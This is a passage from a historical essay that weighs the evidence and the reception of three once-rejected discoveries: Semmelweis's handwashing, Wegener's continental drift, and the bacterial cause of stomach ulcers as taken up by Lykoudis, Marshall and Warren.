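The fall in deaths looks large when measured from April. Semmelweis's colleague Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery in an editorial in December 1847, writing that deaths had dropped from 18 per cent to 2.45. Kadar and Croft rightly call his averages unrepresentative. From January to March, before anyone used chlorine, 27 of 928 women died (2.9 per cent). From June to December, with chlorine, 56 of 1,841 died (3.0 per cent). A doctor who saw the whole year could reasonably have thought that April and May were an epidemic that ended by itself.

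Semmelweis answered this in his book. The previous assistant had seldom gone to the morgue that winter, and the students had followed his example. When Semmelweis took over again in March, he dissected corpses nearly every morning and went straight on to the women in labour. He wrote that "only God knows" how many patients had died early because of him. His explanation fits the figures, but he published it 14 years later. He also wrongly claimed that the first clinic's death rate in the last seven months of 1847 was lower than the second clinic's, which was only 1 per cent that year.

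### From corpses to all decaying matter

At first Semmelweis required doctors and students to wash in chlorine only when they entered the labour room, and allowed soap and water between patients. In October 1847 a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb took the bed where the rounds began. The doctors and students examined twelve women in labour after her, and eleven of them died. Semmelweis concluded that matter from living patients could also cause the disease, and he ordered staff to wash in chlorine after examining any such patient. In November a woman arrived with a festering knee, and nearly all the patients in her room died. Her genitals were healthy, so nobody could have carried the infection from them. Semmelweis decided the foul matter had travelled through the air, and he isolated such patients from then on.

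Semmelweis's theory now covered any decaying animal matter, from the dead or the living. He later added "self-infection", in which tissue decays inside the mother's body. This made the theory hard to refute, because he could attribute any case without a visible outside source to decaying matter inside the patient.

Lynøe and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of 1847 to the cancer patient. Her case accounts for only part of them, because the death rate had already risen in September, before she arrived. Without the twelve women examined after her, the rate for the last seven months of 1847 would still have been about 2.5 per cent.

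The results for 1848 were much better evidence. Only 45 of 3,556 women died in the first clinic, and none died in March or August. The death rate for the whole hospital was 1.3 per cent, whereas it had been at least 2.2 per cent in every year from 1823, when routine dissection began, to 1846. Chlorine probably did not cause all of this improvement, because deaths also fell by about two thirds between 1846 and 1847 in the second clinic, where staff did not use it. But the gap between the clinics closed, which a passing citywide epidemic would not explain.

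### Supporters and opponents

Hebra likened the discovery to Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine. Karl Rokitansky, the hospital's leading pathologist, and the physician Josef Skoda also supported Semmelweis, as did Gustav Michaelis in Kiel. Skoda persuaded the medical faculty to appoint a commission to examine the evidence, including whether past deaths had risen and fallen with the students' work in the autopsy room. Klein, who had no seat on the commission, protested, and the ministry stopped the commission before it started work.

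Semmelweis's supporters may have had their own motives. In *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, Jadraque and Carter (2017) describe a struggle for control of the medical school between younger professors such as Skoda and older ones such as Klein. They think the younger men used Semmelweis's success to discredit Klein. After Semmelweis left Vienna, neither Skoda nor Rokitansky mentioned him in lectures or publications, even when discussing childbed fever.

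Opponents gave scientific reasons. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, argued that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient, and that the improvement was a statistical fluctuation. Wieger published the first clinic's yearly figures in April 1849, including those for 1848, and a Paris medical journal replied that the fall in mortality "could be due to a completely different circumstance". Its editors wrote that everyone knew how capriciously epidemics of childbed fever came and went. Klein made the same objection. The objection was sound against Hebra's editorial but weaker against the results for 1848, and comparing the two clinics would have largely answered it.

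In 1849 Semmelweis and a colleague tested his theory by putting infectious matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth. Seven developed damage like that in the dead mothers. A second series the next year gave ambiguous results, and Ernst Brücke, the professor who ran it, advised Semmelweis to continue the trial in the clinic. Semmelweis could not, because his post had ended in March 1849 and Klein had refused to extend it. He lectured on his work to the Vienna doctors in May 1850, and in October he left abruptly for Budapest, where he later became a professor.

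His successor, Carl Braun, opposed his theory for the rest of his career, and Semmelweis accused him of giving up chlorine handwashing. Jadraque and Carter checked the accusation against the hospital's figures. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, Braun's clinic had about 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. If the death rate of 1846 had returned, there would have been about 2,200 more. They conclude that Braun kept up the washing, as he said he did. Their figures stop just before 1854, when 9.1 per cent of the first clinic's patients died. But the second clinic also had a bad year, and from 1848 to 1859 the two clinics' death rates were close, at 3.6 and 3.1 per cent.

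Braun listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses 28th, but he gave it nearly a third of his discussion. He also banned students who had touched a corpse from examining women that day. He thus accepted the precaution but rejected Semmelweis's claim that decaying matter was the only cause.

British doctors were unimpressed for a different reason. Semmelweis's advice was hardly new to them. Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had argued in 1795 that childbed fever was contagious, and Lynøe and colleagues report that doctors in the British Isles were already washing with chlorine. But they thought the disease passed from patient to patient, whereas Semmelweis traced it to decaying matter from any source, including women who did not have childbed fever. As evidence, he cited Dublin's large maternity hospital, where students did no autopsies and only about 1 per cent of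 patients died between 1841 and 1846.

Historians disagree about how much Semmelweis changed practice elsewhere. Allchin, in *The Tragic Hero of Childbed Fever*, says that doctors in England and much of Germany adopted handwashing, while Loudon says he had very little effect on obstetrics. British doctors had their own reasons for washing, so their practice is poor evidence of his influence. Loudon credits the later fall in deaths to Joseph Lister, the surgeon who developed antiseptic methods without having heard of Semmelweis.

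### The late book and the angry letters

Semmelweis disliked writing and hoped the truth would spread without him. His first papers on childbed fever appeared in the late 1850s. His book, dated 1861, ran to more than 500 pages and mixed clear argument with repetitive attacks on his critics. He then wrote to opponents directly, calling one a murderer who deserved to go down in history as a "medical Nero" and telling another that he had been a partner in a massacre. His family committed him to an asylum in 1865, where attendants beat him, and he died of an infection two weeks later.

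Loudon calls Semmelweis dogmatic and "intolerant to the point of paranoia" of criticism, but *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls it a myth that his character caused the rejection of his work. For Vienna, the evidence supports the second view. He wrote the abusive letters more than ten years after he lost his post there, and colleagues from his Vienna years remembered him as "genial". His silence probably did more harm, because for years doctors had to judge his evidence from other people's reports. Skoda's 1849 lecture, for example, mentioned only corpses as a source of infection, which made the theory look narrower than it was.

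### A model reasoner?

Philosophers have used the case for decades to illustrate how science works. Carl Hempel's textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) presents it as a series of tests. Each hypothesis predicts that some change will lower the death rate, and Semmelweis discards it when the rate stays the same. Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, puts more weight on the contrast between the clinics, because a good explanation had to account for the higher death rate in one of them. Both accounts fit how Semmelweis found the cause of that difference, but they fit much less well with how he concluded that every case of childbed fever came from decaying matter. In the six years before 1847, 691 women had died in the second clinic, where the students did not dissect, so particles from corpses could hardly explain most of those deaths.

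In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), Dana Tulodziecki argues that Semmelweis was not an excellent reasoner and that the long rejection of his views is therefore no mystery. She adds that he had already insisted twice, without success, that he had found the only cause of the disease. Kadar and Croft deny this, saying that he never published the earlier versions and that his own first public account, an 1850 lecture, already included self-infection. They seem right about what doctors had heard from him, but they go too far in saying that his theory never changed. In his own book, he describes how the patients of October and November 1847 led him to widen it.

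Tulodziecki's general verdict is partly right. Semmelweis drew a conclusion much broader than his evidence, miscalculated, and misstated how the clinics compared in 1847. He also defined childbed fever as a fever caused by absorbing decaying animal matter, which ruled out any other cause by definition. One critic called this a verbal trick. But none of these faults undermines his explanation of why the first clinic was deadlier, which he had tested well by the end of 1848.

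Lynøe and colleagues put most of the blame on the establishment. They call the resistance "eminence-based", meaning that it rested on senior doctors' authority and theories. Accepting the results would also have made those doctors responsible for thousands of deaths. That responsibility was a burden even for doctors who agreed with Semmelweis. Michaelis, his supporter in Kiel, killed himself after concluding that he had infected a member of his own family.

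Uppsala University publicised the paper in February 2025. Klingvall, in *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?*, summarises it as finding that doctors rejected the discovery because it did not fit accepted ways of thinking, not because the evidence was weak. But the paper partly blames Hebra for publishing "preliminary and suboptimal results" too early, which concedes that the first evidence was weak. It also suggests that a misprint misled people, because a table gives 912 births for February 1847 instead of 312, making the death rate before handwashing began look too low. But that table is in the 1861 book, and Hebra's editorial had made the earlier death rate look too high.

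The paper also states that the results for 1848 stayed unpublished until 1861. But Wieger had published them in 1849, and the Paris editors still did not accept them, so the delay can't fully explain the rejection. Prejudice probably played a part, especially in Vienna, where the ministry blocked the inquiry. But critics had good reason to doubt that one cause explained every case of childbed fever.

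### The practice and the theory

Later evidence showed that Semmelweis was right that doctors' hands carried the disease and that chlorine could stop them from spreading it. He was wrong that decaying matter was the only cause. Bacteria cause the disease, and they can come from a healthy person's throat as well as from a corpse. Chlorine worked because it killed them, although he had chosen it for its effect on the smell. A hospital director in 1849 could have seen that the washing was worth testing without accepting the theory, since it cost little and might save hundreds of lives. Hebra had asked other maternity hospitals to try it and report their results, but Kadar and Croft know of no reply.

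The heroic version of the story came later. Loudon dates the revival of Semmelweis's reputation to a Hungarian doctor's paper of 1887. A review of a biography, *Semmelweiss* (1910), blamed official prejudice and professional jealousy for his difficulties. An article for clinicians, *The Short, Unhappy Life of Ignaz Semmelweis* (2023), describes him as "driven into exile", although he went home to Budapest and became a professor there.

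The "Semmelweis reflex" is a modern name for automatically rejecting new evidence because it contradicts established beliefs. The term fits some of the responses to Semmelweis better than others. Levy and the Paris editors gave reasons, and Braun seems to have kept using chlorine while disputing the theory. The ministry came closer to automatic rejection when it stopped Skoda's commission before anyone had looked at the records.

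## Wegener and continental drift

Alfred Wegener was a German meteorologist who argued in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists rejected the theory in the debates of the 1920s, but most accepted in the 1960s that continents move. Unlike Semmelweis, who was a doctor disagreeing with other doctors, Wegener came from outside the field he challenged. He had been reading geology seriously for only a few months when he told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that they had misunderstood how continents and oceans formed.

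### Sunken land and floating continents

In 1912 many European geologists still believed that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared it to a drying apple, with mountains as the wrinkles in its skin. In his theory, large pieces of the crust collapsed to form ocean basins, so land could become sea floor and vice versa. Most American geologists followed James Dwight Dana, who agreed that the Earth was contracting but thought continents and oceans were permanent.

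The Europeans relied on fossils. The same extinct land plants and animals turned up on continents now thousands of kilometres apart, so the Europeans assumed that broad land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. The Americans could point to gravity measurements, which showed that the ocean floor is made of denser rock than the continents and that the two balance each other, as if the continents were floating. Geologists call this balance isostasy.

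Wegener (1912), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente*, the printed version of his lecture, gave figures that show why a floating continent can't sink. He took a continent to be about 100 km thick and 2.8 times as dense as water, and the rock of the ocean floor to be 2.9 times as dense. The continents stand on average 0.7 km above sea level and the ocean floor lies 4.3 km below it. A column of continent then weighs about as much as a column of ocean of the same width reaching down to the same depth:

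continent: 100 km of rock × 2.8 = 280

ocean: 4.3 km of water × 1.0 + 95 km of rock × 2.9 = 279.8

A land bridge of the lighter rock could no more sink to the bottom of the Atlantic than an iceberg could. Wegener thought both sides had good arguments but drew conclusions that went too far. The American geologist Bailey Willis had declared the permanence of the oceans "outside the category of debatable questions", but permanent oceans left the fossils unexplained. The fossils were compatible with isostasy if the continents had once lain side by side and then drifted apart.

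The theory of a shrinking Earth had other problems too. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, mentions maps of the Alps and the Appalachians showing that folding had shortened the layers of rock by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain. Physicists had also found that radioactive rocks give off heat, which undermined the assumption of steady cooling. Geologists were therefore already looking for a new theory. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea of moving continents back to the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that America had been torn away from Europe and Africa. Wegener named several predecessors, but he argued the case far more fully than they had.

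### The evidence for drift

Wegener first thought of continental drift in 1910, when he noticed on a world map how well the two coasts of the Atlantic fit together. In *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, the third edition of his book on the theory, Wegener (1922) recalls that he thought the idea improbable and dropped it. In the autumn of 1911 he happened upon a survey of the fossil evidence for an old land connection between Brazil and Africa, and he started to search the geological literature.

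Wegener found that the rocks on either side of the Atlantic matched, as the coastlines did. A belt of mountains folded in the coal-forming Carboniferous period runs west across Europe and breaks off at the coasts of Brittany and south-west Ireland. A similar belt breaks off in Nova Scotia and Newfoundland, and the coal beds of North America look like a continuation of the European ones. Geologists had already noticed the match and supposed that the middle of the range lay under the Atlantic. But as the geographer Albrecht Penck had pointed out, the missing piece would have to be longer than all the known parts together.

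People often overestimate how much fossils helped Wegener's case. The fossils showed that continents had been connected and roughly when the connection ended. According to the Geological Society of London's *100 years of mobilism*, he used published data to work out that the species of Africa and Brazil began to diverge late in the Early Cretaceous. But he admitted in 1912 that such findings fitted a sunken land bridge just as well as a moving continent. Geologists needed other evidence, such as isostasy, to choose between the two explanations.

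The best of that other evidence came from an ice age in the Permian period, more than 250 million years ago, when ice sheets left scratched rock and rubble in South Africa, Australia, India and South America. The palaeontologist Ernst Koken had tried to fit these places around a pole without moving the continents. Even with the South Pole in the most favourable position, the middle of the Indian Ocean, the farthest ice sheets in Africa, Australia and India lay only 30 to 33 degrees from the equator, and the South American ones almost on it. Hardly any part of the Earth could have escaped such an ice age, yet Mexico, which would have been at the North Pole, had no trace of ice. When Wegener reassembled the continents, all the glaciated regions came together around the southern tip of Africa.

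One deposit near Boston seemed to contradict Wegener's reconstruction. Geologists took it for glacial rubble from a time when he placed Boston near the equator. In 1924 he and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, suggested that the deposit was either wrongly dated or not glacial. Geologists later found that it was hundreds of millions of years older than they had thought, but at the time a critic could easily have taken the suggestion for an excuse.

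### How fast Greenland moves

Wegener's worst mistakes concerned the North Atlantic. He thought Greenland and Europe were still joined during the last ice ages. Steppe animals had lived in central Europe in the warm spells between glaciations, and a dry steppe climate seemed impossible to him with an ocean so close to the west. In fact, Greenland and Europe began to separate in the Eocene, roughly 50 million years ago.

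Because speed is distance divided by time, a separation date that is far too recent gives a speed that is far too high. In 1912 Wegener estimated that Greenland was moving away from Europe at about 2 metres a year. By 1922 he had moved the separation even closer to the present, and these are some of the figures he gave:

| Places | Distance (km) | Separation (years ago) | Movement (metres a year) |
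|---|---|---|---|
| Sabine Island (Greenland) and Bear Island | 1,070 | 50,000–100,000 | 21–11 |
| Cape Farewell (Greenland) and Scotland | 1,780 | 50,000–100,000 | 36–18 |
| Newfoundland and Ireland | 2,410 | 2–4 million | 1.2–0.6 |
| Cape São Roque (Brazil) and Cameroon | 4,880 | 20 million | 0.2 |

If Greenland took 50 million years to travel the 1,070 km in the first row, it moved about 2 centimetres a year. Wegener's 1912 estimate was therefore about a hundred times too high, and the estimates in the first row were 500 to 1,000 times too high. His figure for Brazil and Africa was much closer, at perhaps six times the true speed.

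Measurements seemed to confirm the high speeds. Expeditions had determined the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. The Danish explorer J. P. Koch compared the results and found that Greenland had apparently moved 420 metres west between 1823 and 1870 (9 metres a year) and 1,190 metres between 1870 and 1907 (32 metres a year). All three expeditions had calculated longitude by observing the Moon, with estimated errors of about 124, 124 and 256 metres. Koch argued that error could account for the 1,190 metres only if it were four or five times the estimate, which he considered absurd. A critic, Burmeister, replied that with so few observations the error could well be that large. Wegener conceded that this was true in theory and that more precise measurements were necessary, but thought Burmeister was going too far.

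Burmeister was right. At 2 centimetres a year, Greenland moved less than 2 metres between 1823 and 1907, so nearly all of the 1,610 metres was error. Wegener was more cautious about measurements between Europe and North America, admitting that any change might be too small to detect.

Wegener's wrong dates did lasting damage to his theory because other scientists tested them. An international campaign from 1925 to 1933 measured longitudes again and found no significant movement. This counted against drift, although no instrument of the time could have detected movement of centimetres a year. In 1943 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson used fossil mammals to look for recent land connections, long after geologists had evidence that the Atlantic had opened much earlier than Wegener thought. Both tests could refute Wegener's dates but had little bearing on whether the continents had moved.

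### The question of mechanism

Wegener could not explain what moved the continents, and textbooks often give this as the reason geologists rejected drift. In 1912 he mentioned the pull of the Moon and chance currents inside the Earth, but said it was too early to analyse causes. By 1922 he had written a chapter on possible forces, including a slight one that pushes continents from the poles towards the equator. The forces he favoured were much too weak to move continents.

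The physicist James Trefil, writing for the American Physical Society, says that nobody could think of a mechanism for continental drift. Oreskes replies that this standard explanation is false, because geologists debated several mechanisms.

They first had to decide whether continents could move through solid rock at all. Wegener compared the rock beneath them to black pitch, which shatters under a hammer but spreads under its own weight if left alone, so that lead balls slowly sink into it. Scandinavia provided an example on a large scale. It was still rising by about a metre a century, thousands of years after the ice that had weighed it down had melted, so the rock below must be able to flow. But that was vertical movement with a known cause, and drift required a force that acted sideways. Three geologists proposed one:

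- John Joly, in Ireland, thought that radioactive heat built up under the continents until the rock there began to melt. During these periods even weak forces could shift the continents.
- Reginald Daly, at Harvard, thought that sediment piling up at the edges of a continent upset its balance until it broke, and that the pieces then slid downhill over a glassy layer.
- Arthur Holmes, in Britain, thought that radioactive heat made the rock of the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, circulate slowly. It rose under the mid-ocean ridges and sank at the ocean deeps, carrying the continents along like a conveyor belt.

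Geologists read and cited Holmes widely, and mantle convection is now the accepted cause, so Oreskes is right that mechanisms were available. But in the 1930s a sceptic could fairly answer that nobody had observed convection in the mantle or shown that it was strong enough to move continents. The best argument against the textbook explanation is that in the 1960s geologists accepted a theory of how pieces of the crust move and went on arguing about what drives them. They evidently didn't need an agreed cause once the evidence of movement was strong.

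### The American reaction

Hostility to continental drift was greatest in the United States. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, argues that the theory seemed to conflict with American geologists' basic standards of practice.

American geologists prized the method of multiple working hypotheses, in which a geologist considers several explanations at once and tests each against the observations. They thought Wegener had chosen his theory first and then looked for support. The complaint had some basis, since his 1912 lecture opens by proposing that wherever geologists had assumed that land bridges sank, they should now assume that continents had split and drifted. But he also asked his audience to treat this as a working hypothesis until astronomers had measured the movement.

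The second reason was technical. A mountain range can be in balance because its rock is lighter than the rock around it, as John Henry Pratt had proposed, or because its crust is thicker and reaches deeper, as George Airy had. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie adopted Pratt's version, assumed that the balance was complete at the same depth everywhere, and predicted the effects on gravity across the United States very precisely. Their colleagues came to see this as proof of Pratt's model. Colliding continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which the model did not allow, so the Americans kept the model and rejected drift. The accurate predictions were a good reason to trust the calculations, but weaker evidence that the crust had the simple structure Hayford and Bowie had assumed.

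The third was uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists should interpret the past by processes and conditions they can observe today. For example, they inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that the tropics had always had tropical animals. If continents and oceans had been arranged quite differently, that inference was unsafe, and present conditions were a less reliable guide to the past.

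Americans did not hold their own explanation of the fossils to the same standard. In the early 1930s Willis and the palaeontologist Charles Schuchert proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents from time to time and then subsided. The only evidence for most of these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the idea was widely accepted. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the two men's coordinated articles of 1932 did much to defeat drift in America, and blames a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion. It considers the famous 1926 symposium in New York much less important than the volume of papers published under the symposium's name in 1928.

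Europeans were more receptive, though they were divided. When the third edition of Wegener's book appeared in English in 1924, the president of the Geological Society of London wrote the foreword, as *To Reconcile Historical Geology with Isostasy* notes. Dutch geologists who worked in Indonesia welcomed the theory because it solved problems they faced there. Most Belgian and Italian geologists rejected it, and the British geologist Philip Lake called Wegener "quite devoid of critical faculty".

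### The magnetic evidence

Many rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. The field is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles, so the angle of an old rock's magnetisation shows how far from the pole it formed. In the 1950s two groups of British geophysicists, one under Patrick Blackett in London and the other under Keith Runcorn in Cambridge and later Newcastle, used such measurements to work out where the poles had been in different periods.

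The rocks had clearly moved relative to the poles. At first most geophysicists preferred to think that the poles had wandered while the continents stayed where they were. But if only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age from every continent should point to the same pole. By the late 1950s, measurements from India and Australia showed that they did not, so the continents must have moved relative to one another.

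The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of convection. He suggested that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, moves outwards and sinks back into the Earth at the ocean trenches. Geophysicists had meanwhile shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, combined the two ideas. They predicted that if the sea floor spreads, it should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism on both sides of a ridge, because lava that hardens there takes on the direction of the field at that moment.

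The stripes should also have particular widths. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago. Where the floor moves away from the ridge at 2 centimetres a year, the first boundary should lie about 16 km from the ridge on each side, and where it moves twice as fast, about 32 km. Matching widths were much less likely to be a coincidence than a resemblance between two coastlines. By 1966 scientists had confirmed the prediction using data from extensive sea-floor surveys that the US Navy had funded for military reasons.

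In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, showed that they could describe the crust's movements as rotations of rigid pieces on a sphere. This became plate tectonics. Wegener had pictured continents moving through the denser rock of the ocean floor, whereas in plate tectonics the continents are embedded in plates that usually also include ocean floor. He also wrongly thought that the continents were steadily becoming smaller, thicker and higher.

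### Did geologists take too long?

Oreskes and Trefil draw opposite lessons from this history. Trefil thinks that scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right to reject continental drift", because the data were poor. With so many rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic, a few were bound to match. Land bridges explained the fossils, and the coasts might have separated when the Earth was still molten. Some of the supposed glacial deposits might not have been glacial, and the Greenland measurements were unreliable. When good data arrived, geologists abandoned a lifetime's belief in under five years. Oreskes thinks that the evidence was already substantial and that a good causal explanation was available. In her view, geologists' earlier commitments, such as to Pratt's isostasy, stood in the way, and the debate could reopen only after they had loosened or dropped them.

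Trefil is right about Greenland and about the force of the new data, but his other objections are less convincing. Land bridges could explain the fossils only if one ignored isostasy, and a separation on a molten planet could not explain why Brazil and Africa shared land animals much later. Chance matches were a real risk, but geologists could test for them in places Wegener had not used. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit did this in South America in 1923 and found many more similarities with his own country. Daly had helped to obtain American money for the trip.

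The difference between European and American reactions supports Oreskes. Geologists in both places had access to the same publications, so evidence alone can't explain why the Americans were so much more hostile. But European geologists as a whole did not accept drift before the 1950s either, which suggests that the evidence was good but not decisive.

Pellegrini goes further than Oreskes, arguing that evidence alone never changes a way of thinking. He cites holdouts such as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who was still complaining in 1969 of biased propaganda for drift. He also cites a survey of American geologists in which 22 per cent had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 per cent by 1977. Most surprisingly, recent converts knew as little of the new literature as determined opponents did, so many geologists presumably followed their colleagues. But in the same survey, those who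 knew the new evidence well had accepted the theory before 1970. This is what one would expect if the evidence persuaded the people who read it and the rest of the field followed them.

A geologist in 1935 could reasonably have doubted continental drift, but it was much less reasonable to call the theory unscientific, as many Americans did, or to lose interest in it. Drift was worth testing because the Permian ice age was very hard to explain if the continents had not moved, and du Toit had shown that a single expedition could produce useful evidence.

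### Wegener's standing

Trefil also denies that Wegener was an outsider, calling him a leader of German science and the director of a major research institution. That description is somewhat exaggerated. The title page of the 1922 edition lists him as head of a department at the German naval observatory in Hamburg and an associate professor of meteorology. He had a doctorate in astronomy, had written a respected textbook on atmospheric physics, and became a full professor of meteorology and geophysics at Graz in 1924. He never trained in geology or held a position in it.

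Wegener was an outsider to geology who contradicted most geologists, but his question also involved gravity, the strength of rock and ancient climates, and on those subjects he was at least as well qualified as his critics. Köppen had warned him against straying into geology. Yet his background in physics probably helped him, because he took isostasy more seriously than geologists who routinely proposed that whole continents had sunk to explain their fossils. Being outside the field also put him at a disadvantage, since he depended on other people's summaries for much of his geology.

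Wegener's status probably had little to do with the rejection of continental drift. Oreskes finds explanations based on his training or nationality unconvincing. When he died on an expedition to Greenland in 1930, the journal Nature gave him a full-page obituary and called his death "a great loss to geophysical science". Eminent geologists, including Daly, Holmes and du Toit, also supported the theory. By the late 1920s geologists associated it with Joly and Holmes as much as with Wegener, but most American geologists still rejected it.

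## Ulcer bacteria: Marshall and Warren, and Lykoudis before them

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or duodenum, the first part of the intestine. For most of the twentieth century doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stomach acid, but the most important cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, decided in 1958 that ulcers were an infection and began treating patients with antibiotics. He failed to convince the medical authorities and died in 1980. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, Australia, reached nearly the same conclusion in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

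All three men had medical degrees. Warren was a hospital pathologist, and Marshall was a trainee working in gastroenterology, the specialty that treats ulcers, so they were insiders or close to it. Lykoudis was more of an outsider because he had no position in gastroenterology or research.

### The case for acid

Lykoudis's contemporaries had good evidence for blaming acid. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how the surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could cause ulcers on its own. He also introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. The operation seemed to work and remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. By the 1950s many researchers thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress and personality, but they still considered acid necessary.

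The bacterial theory had a poor record. Researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875 but couldn't tell which, if any, mattered. In the early twentieth century Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not reproduce his results.

Researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers before 1954, Radomski and colleagues concluded after using digital text analysis to search the previous decade's English-language literature. Many accounts say that a single study published that year ended the theory. In it, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral kind. Researchers who did see bacteria in stomachs thought they were there by accident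 or had arrived after the ulcer formed. The second explanation was reasonable, and Marshall and Warren later had to rule it out.

### Lykoudis's pill

Lykoudis practised in Missolonghi, a small town in western Greece. According to Berche's *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié de la découverte de l'origine infectieuse* (2021), he had suffered from a bleeding stomach ulcer since 1951. During another bleed in 1958 he took antibiotics and recovered completely. He then tried different combinations on his patients and settled on a mixture of the antibiotic streptomycin, a sulphonamide (an older type of antibacterial drug), two intestinal antiseptics and vitamin A. In 1960 he moved to Athens, and the next year he patented the mixture as a pill called Elgaco, a name that combines the Greek words for ulcer, gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) and colitis. He eventually claimed to have treated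 30,000 patients, with nearly perfect results and no toxic effects.

Lykoudis sent a paper to the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1964, and the journal rejected it about two years later. No copy survives, so we can't judge whether the editors were right. The Greek authorities would not approve Elgaco without controlled trials, and drug companies turned it down partly for the same reason. In November 1968 the disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing an unapproved medicine and publicising his method to attract patients. He also faced a criminal indictment, and many former patients came to his support. The physician Kimball Atwood recounts these events in Science-Based Medicine's *H Pylori Plausibility and Greek Tragedy*, relying on a biographical chapter by Basil Rigas and Efstathios Papavassiliou. *John Lykoudis*, a short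 article in The Lancet (Rigas, Feretis and Papavassiliou, 1999), had earlier brought him to the attention of doctors abroad.

Lykoudis's notes on thousands of patients survive, but they don't record how each patient fared. His biographers still believe the treatment worked. They argue that modern knowledge makes this plausible, that many patients testified to it (some citing X-rays of healed ulcers), and that people kept coming from all over Greece. Nobody could have made the first argument in the 1960s. The other two are weak because ulcers often heal and then return. Atwood gives a healing rate of about 30 per cent for patients on a placebo, so a doctor whose pills did nothing would still have had thousands of satisfied patients out of 30,000. Lykoudis also struggled to follow his patients for long, so he couldn't be sure how many relapsed.

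### New instruments

Lykoudis never saw the bacteria he believed he was killing. When regulators pressed him to name the organism, he suggested several known ones but couldn't make a strong case for any of them. Berche is not quite right to excuse him by saying that fibre-optic endoscopy did not exist at the time. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, dates the first fibre-optic instrument for looking into the stomach to 1957 and says doctors were using such instruments by the early 1960s. But endoscopy became standard only in the 1970s, and only later models had a channel for taking tissue samples.

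Without an endoscope, doctors diagnosed ulcers from symptoms and from X-rays taken after the patient swallowed a barium liquid, which made the outline of the stomach visible. The surgeon David Gorski writes in Science-Based Medicine that this could miss a mild ulcer and that doctors couldn't always tell an ulcer from gastritis. They also had no simple, safe way to take good samples from a living patient's stomach. With a flexible endoscope, they could see the ulcer, take fresh tissue from the lining, and check after treatment whether the ulcer had healed and the bacteria had gone. PathologyOutlines' *Helicobacter pylori, a carcinogen of gastric cancer* notes that Warren's hospital had a flexible endoscope in 1979, the year he first noticed the bacteria.

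The bacteria were also hard to grow. *H. pylori* does best in about 5 per cent oxygen, a quarter of the level in air. It grows much more slowly than most bacteria, and hardier ones picked up in the mouth easily crowd it out. Nobody grew any species of *Helicobacter* until 1968, when a laboratory cultured one from mice. In the 1970s Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones, researchers in England, reported spiral bacteria in patients with stomach ulcers, but they managed to grow only an unrelated organism.

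Marshall and Warren used the low-oxygen methods that microbiologists had developed for *Campylobacter*, a similar group of bacteria that causes diarrhoea. Their first 34 attempts still failed, because the laboratory threw away the culture plates after 48 hours, as it did with throat swabs. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005) report in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* that over the Easter weekend of 1982 the technicians were busy with an outbreak of drug-resistant infection and left the next plate in the incubator. On Tuesday 13 April the plate had small transparent colonies on it.

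Luck played a part as well as progress, since waiting five days required no new technology. But a microbiologist in 1960 would have had few fresh samples and little reason to expect such slow-growing bacteria in them. Atwood doubts that anyone could have grown *H. pylori* much earlier than 1982.

With living colonies, researchers could identify the organism, test in the laboratory which drugs killed it, and give a pure culture to a healthy animal or person to see whether disease followed. Other laboratories could also check the finding, and Marshall posted some of his bacteria to Martin Skirrow, a specialist in England. Lykoudis had only his patients' recoveries to offer.

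### The Perth studies

Warren worked with existing tools, a microscope and a silver stain he had already used to look for the bacteria that cause syphilis. Between 1979 and 1982 he collected 135 stomach samples and found that the spiral bacteria tended to occur with gastritis. In 1981 Marshall needed a research project, and the head of gastroenterology suggested that he help Warren. Marshall looked up 25 patients who had many of the bacteria but found no consistent clinical pattern. That September he gave the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient with unexplained stomach pain, and the pain and gastritis cleared up.

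At that point Marshall had the same kind of evidence as Lykoudis that antibiotics helped, but much less of it. Then Chris Sanderson, a senior colleague, told him to "stop buggerising around and do a proper study".

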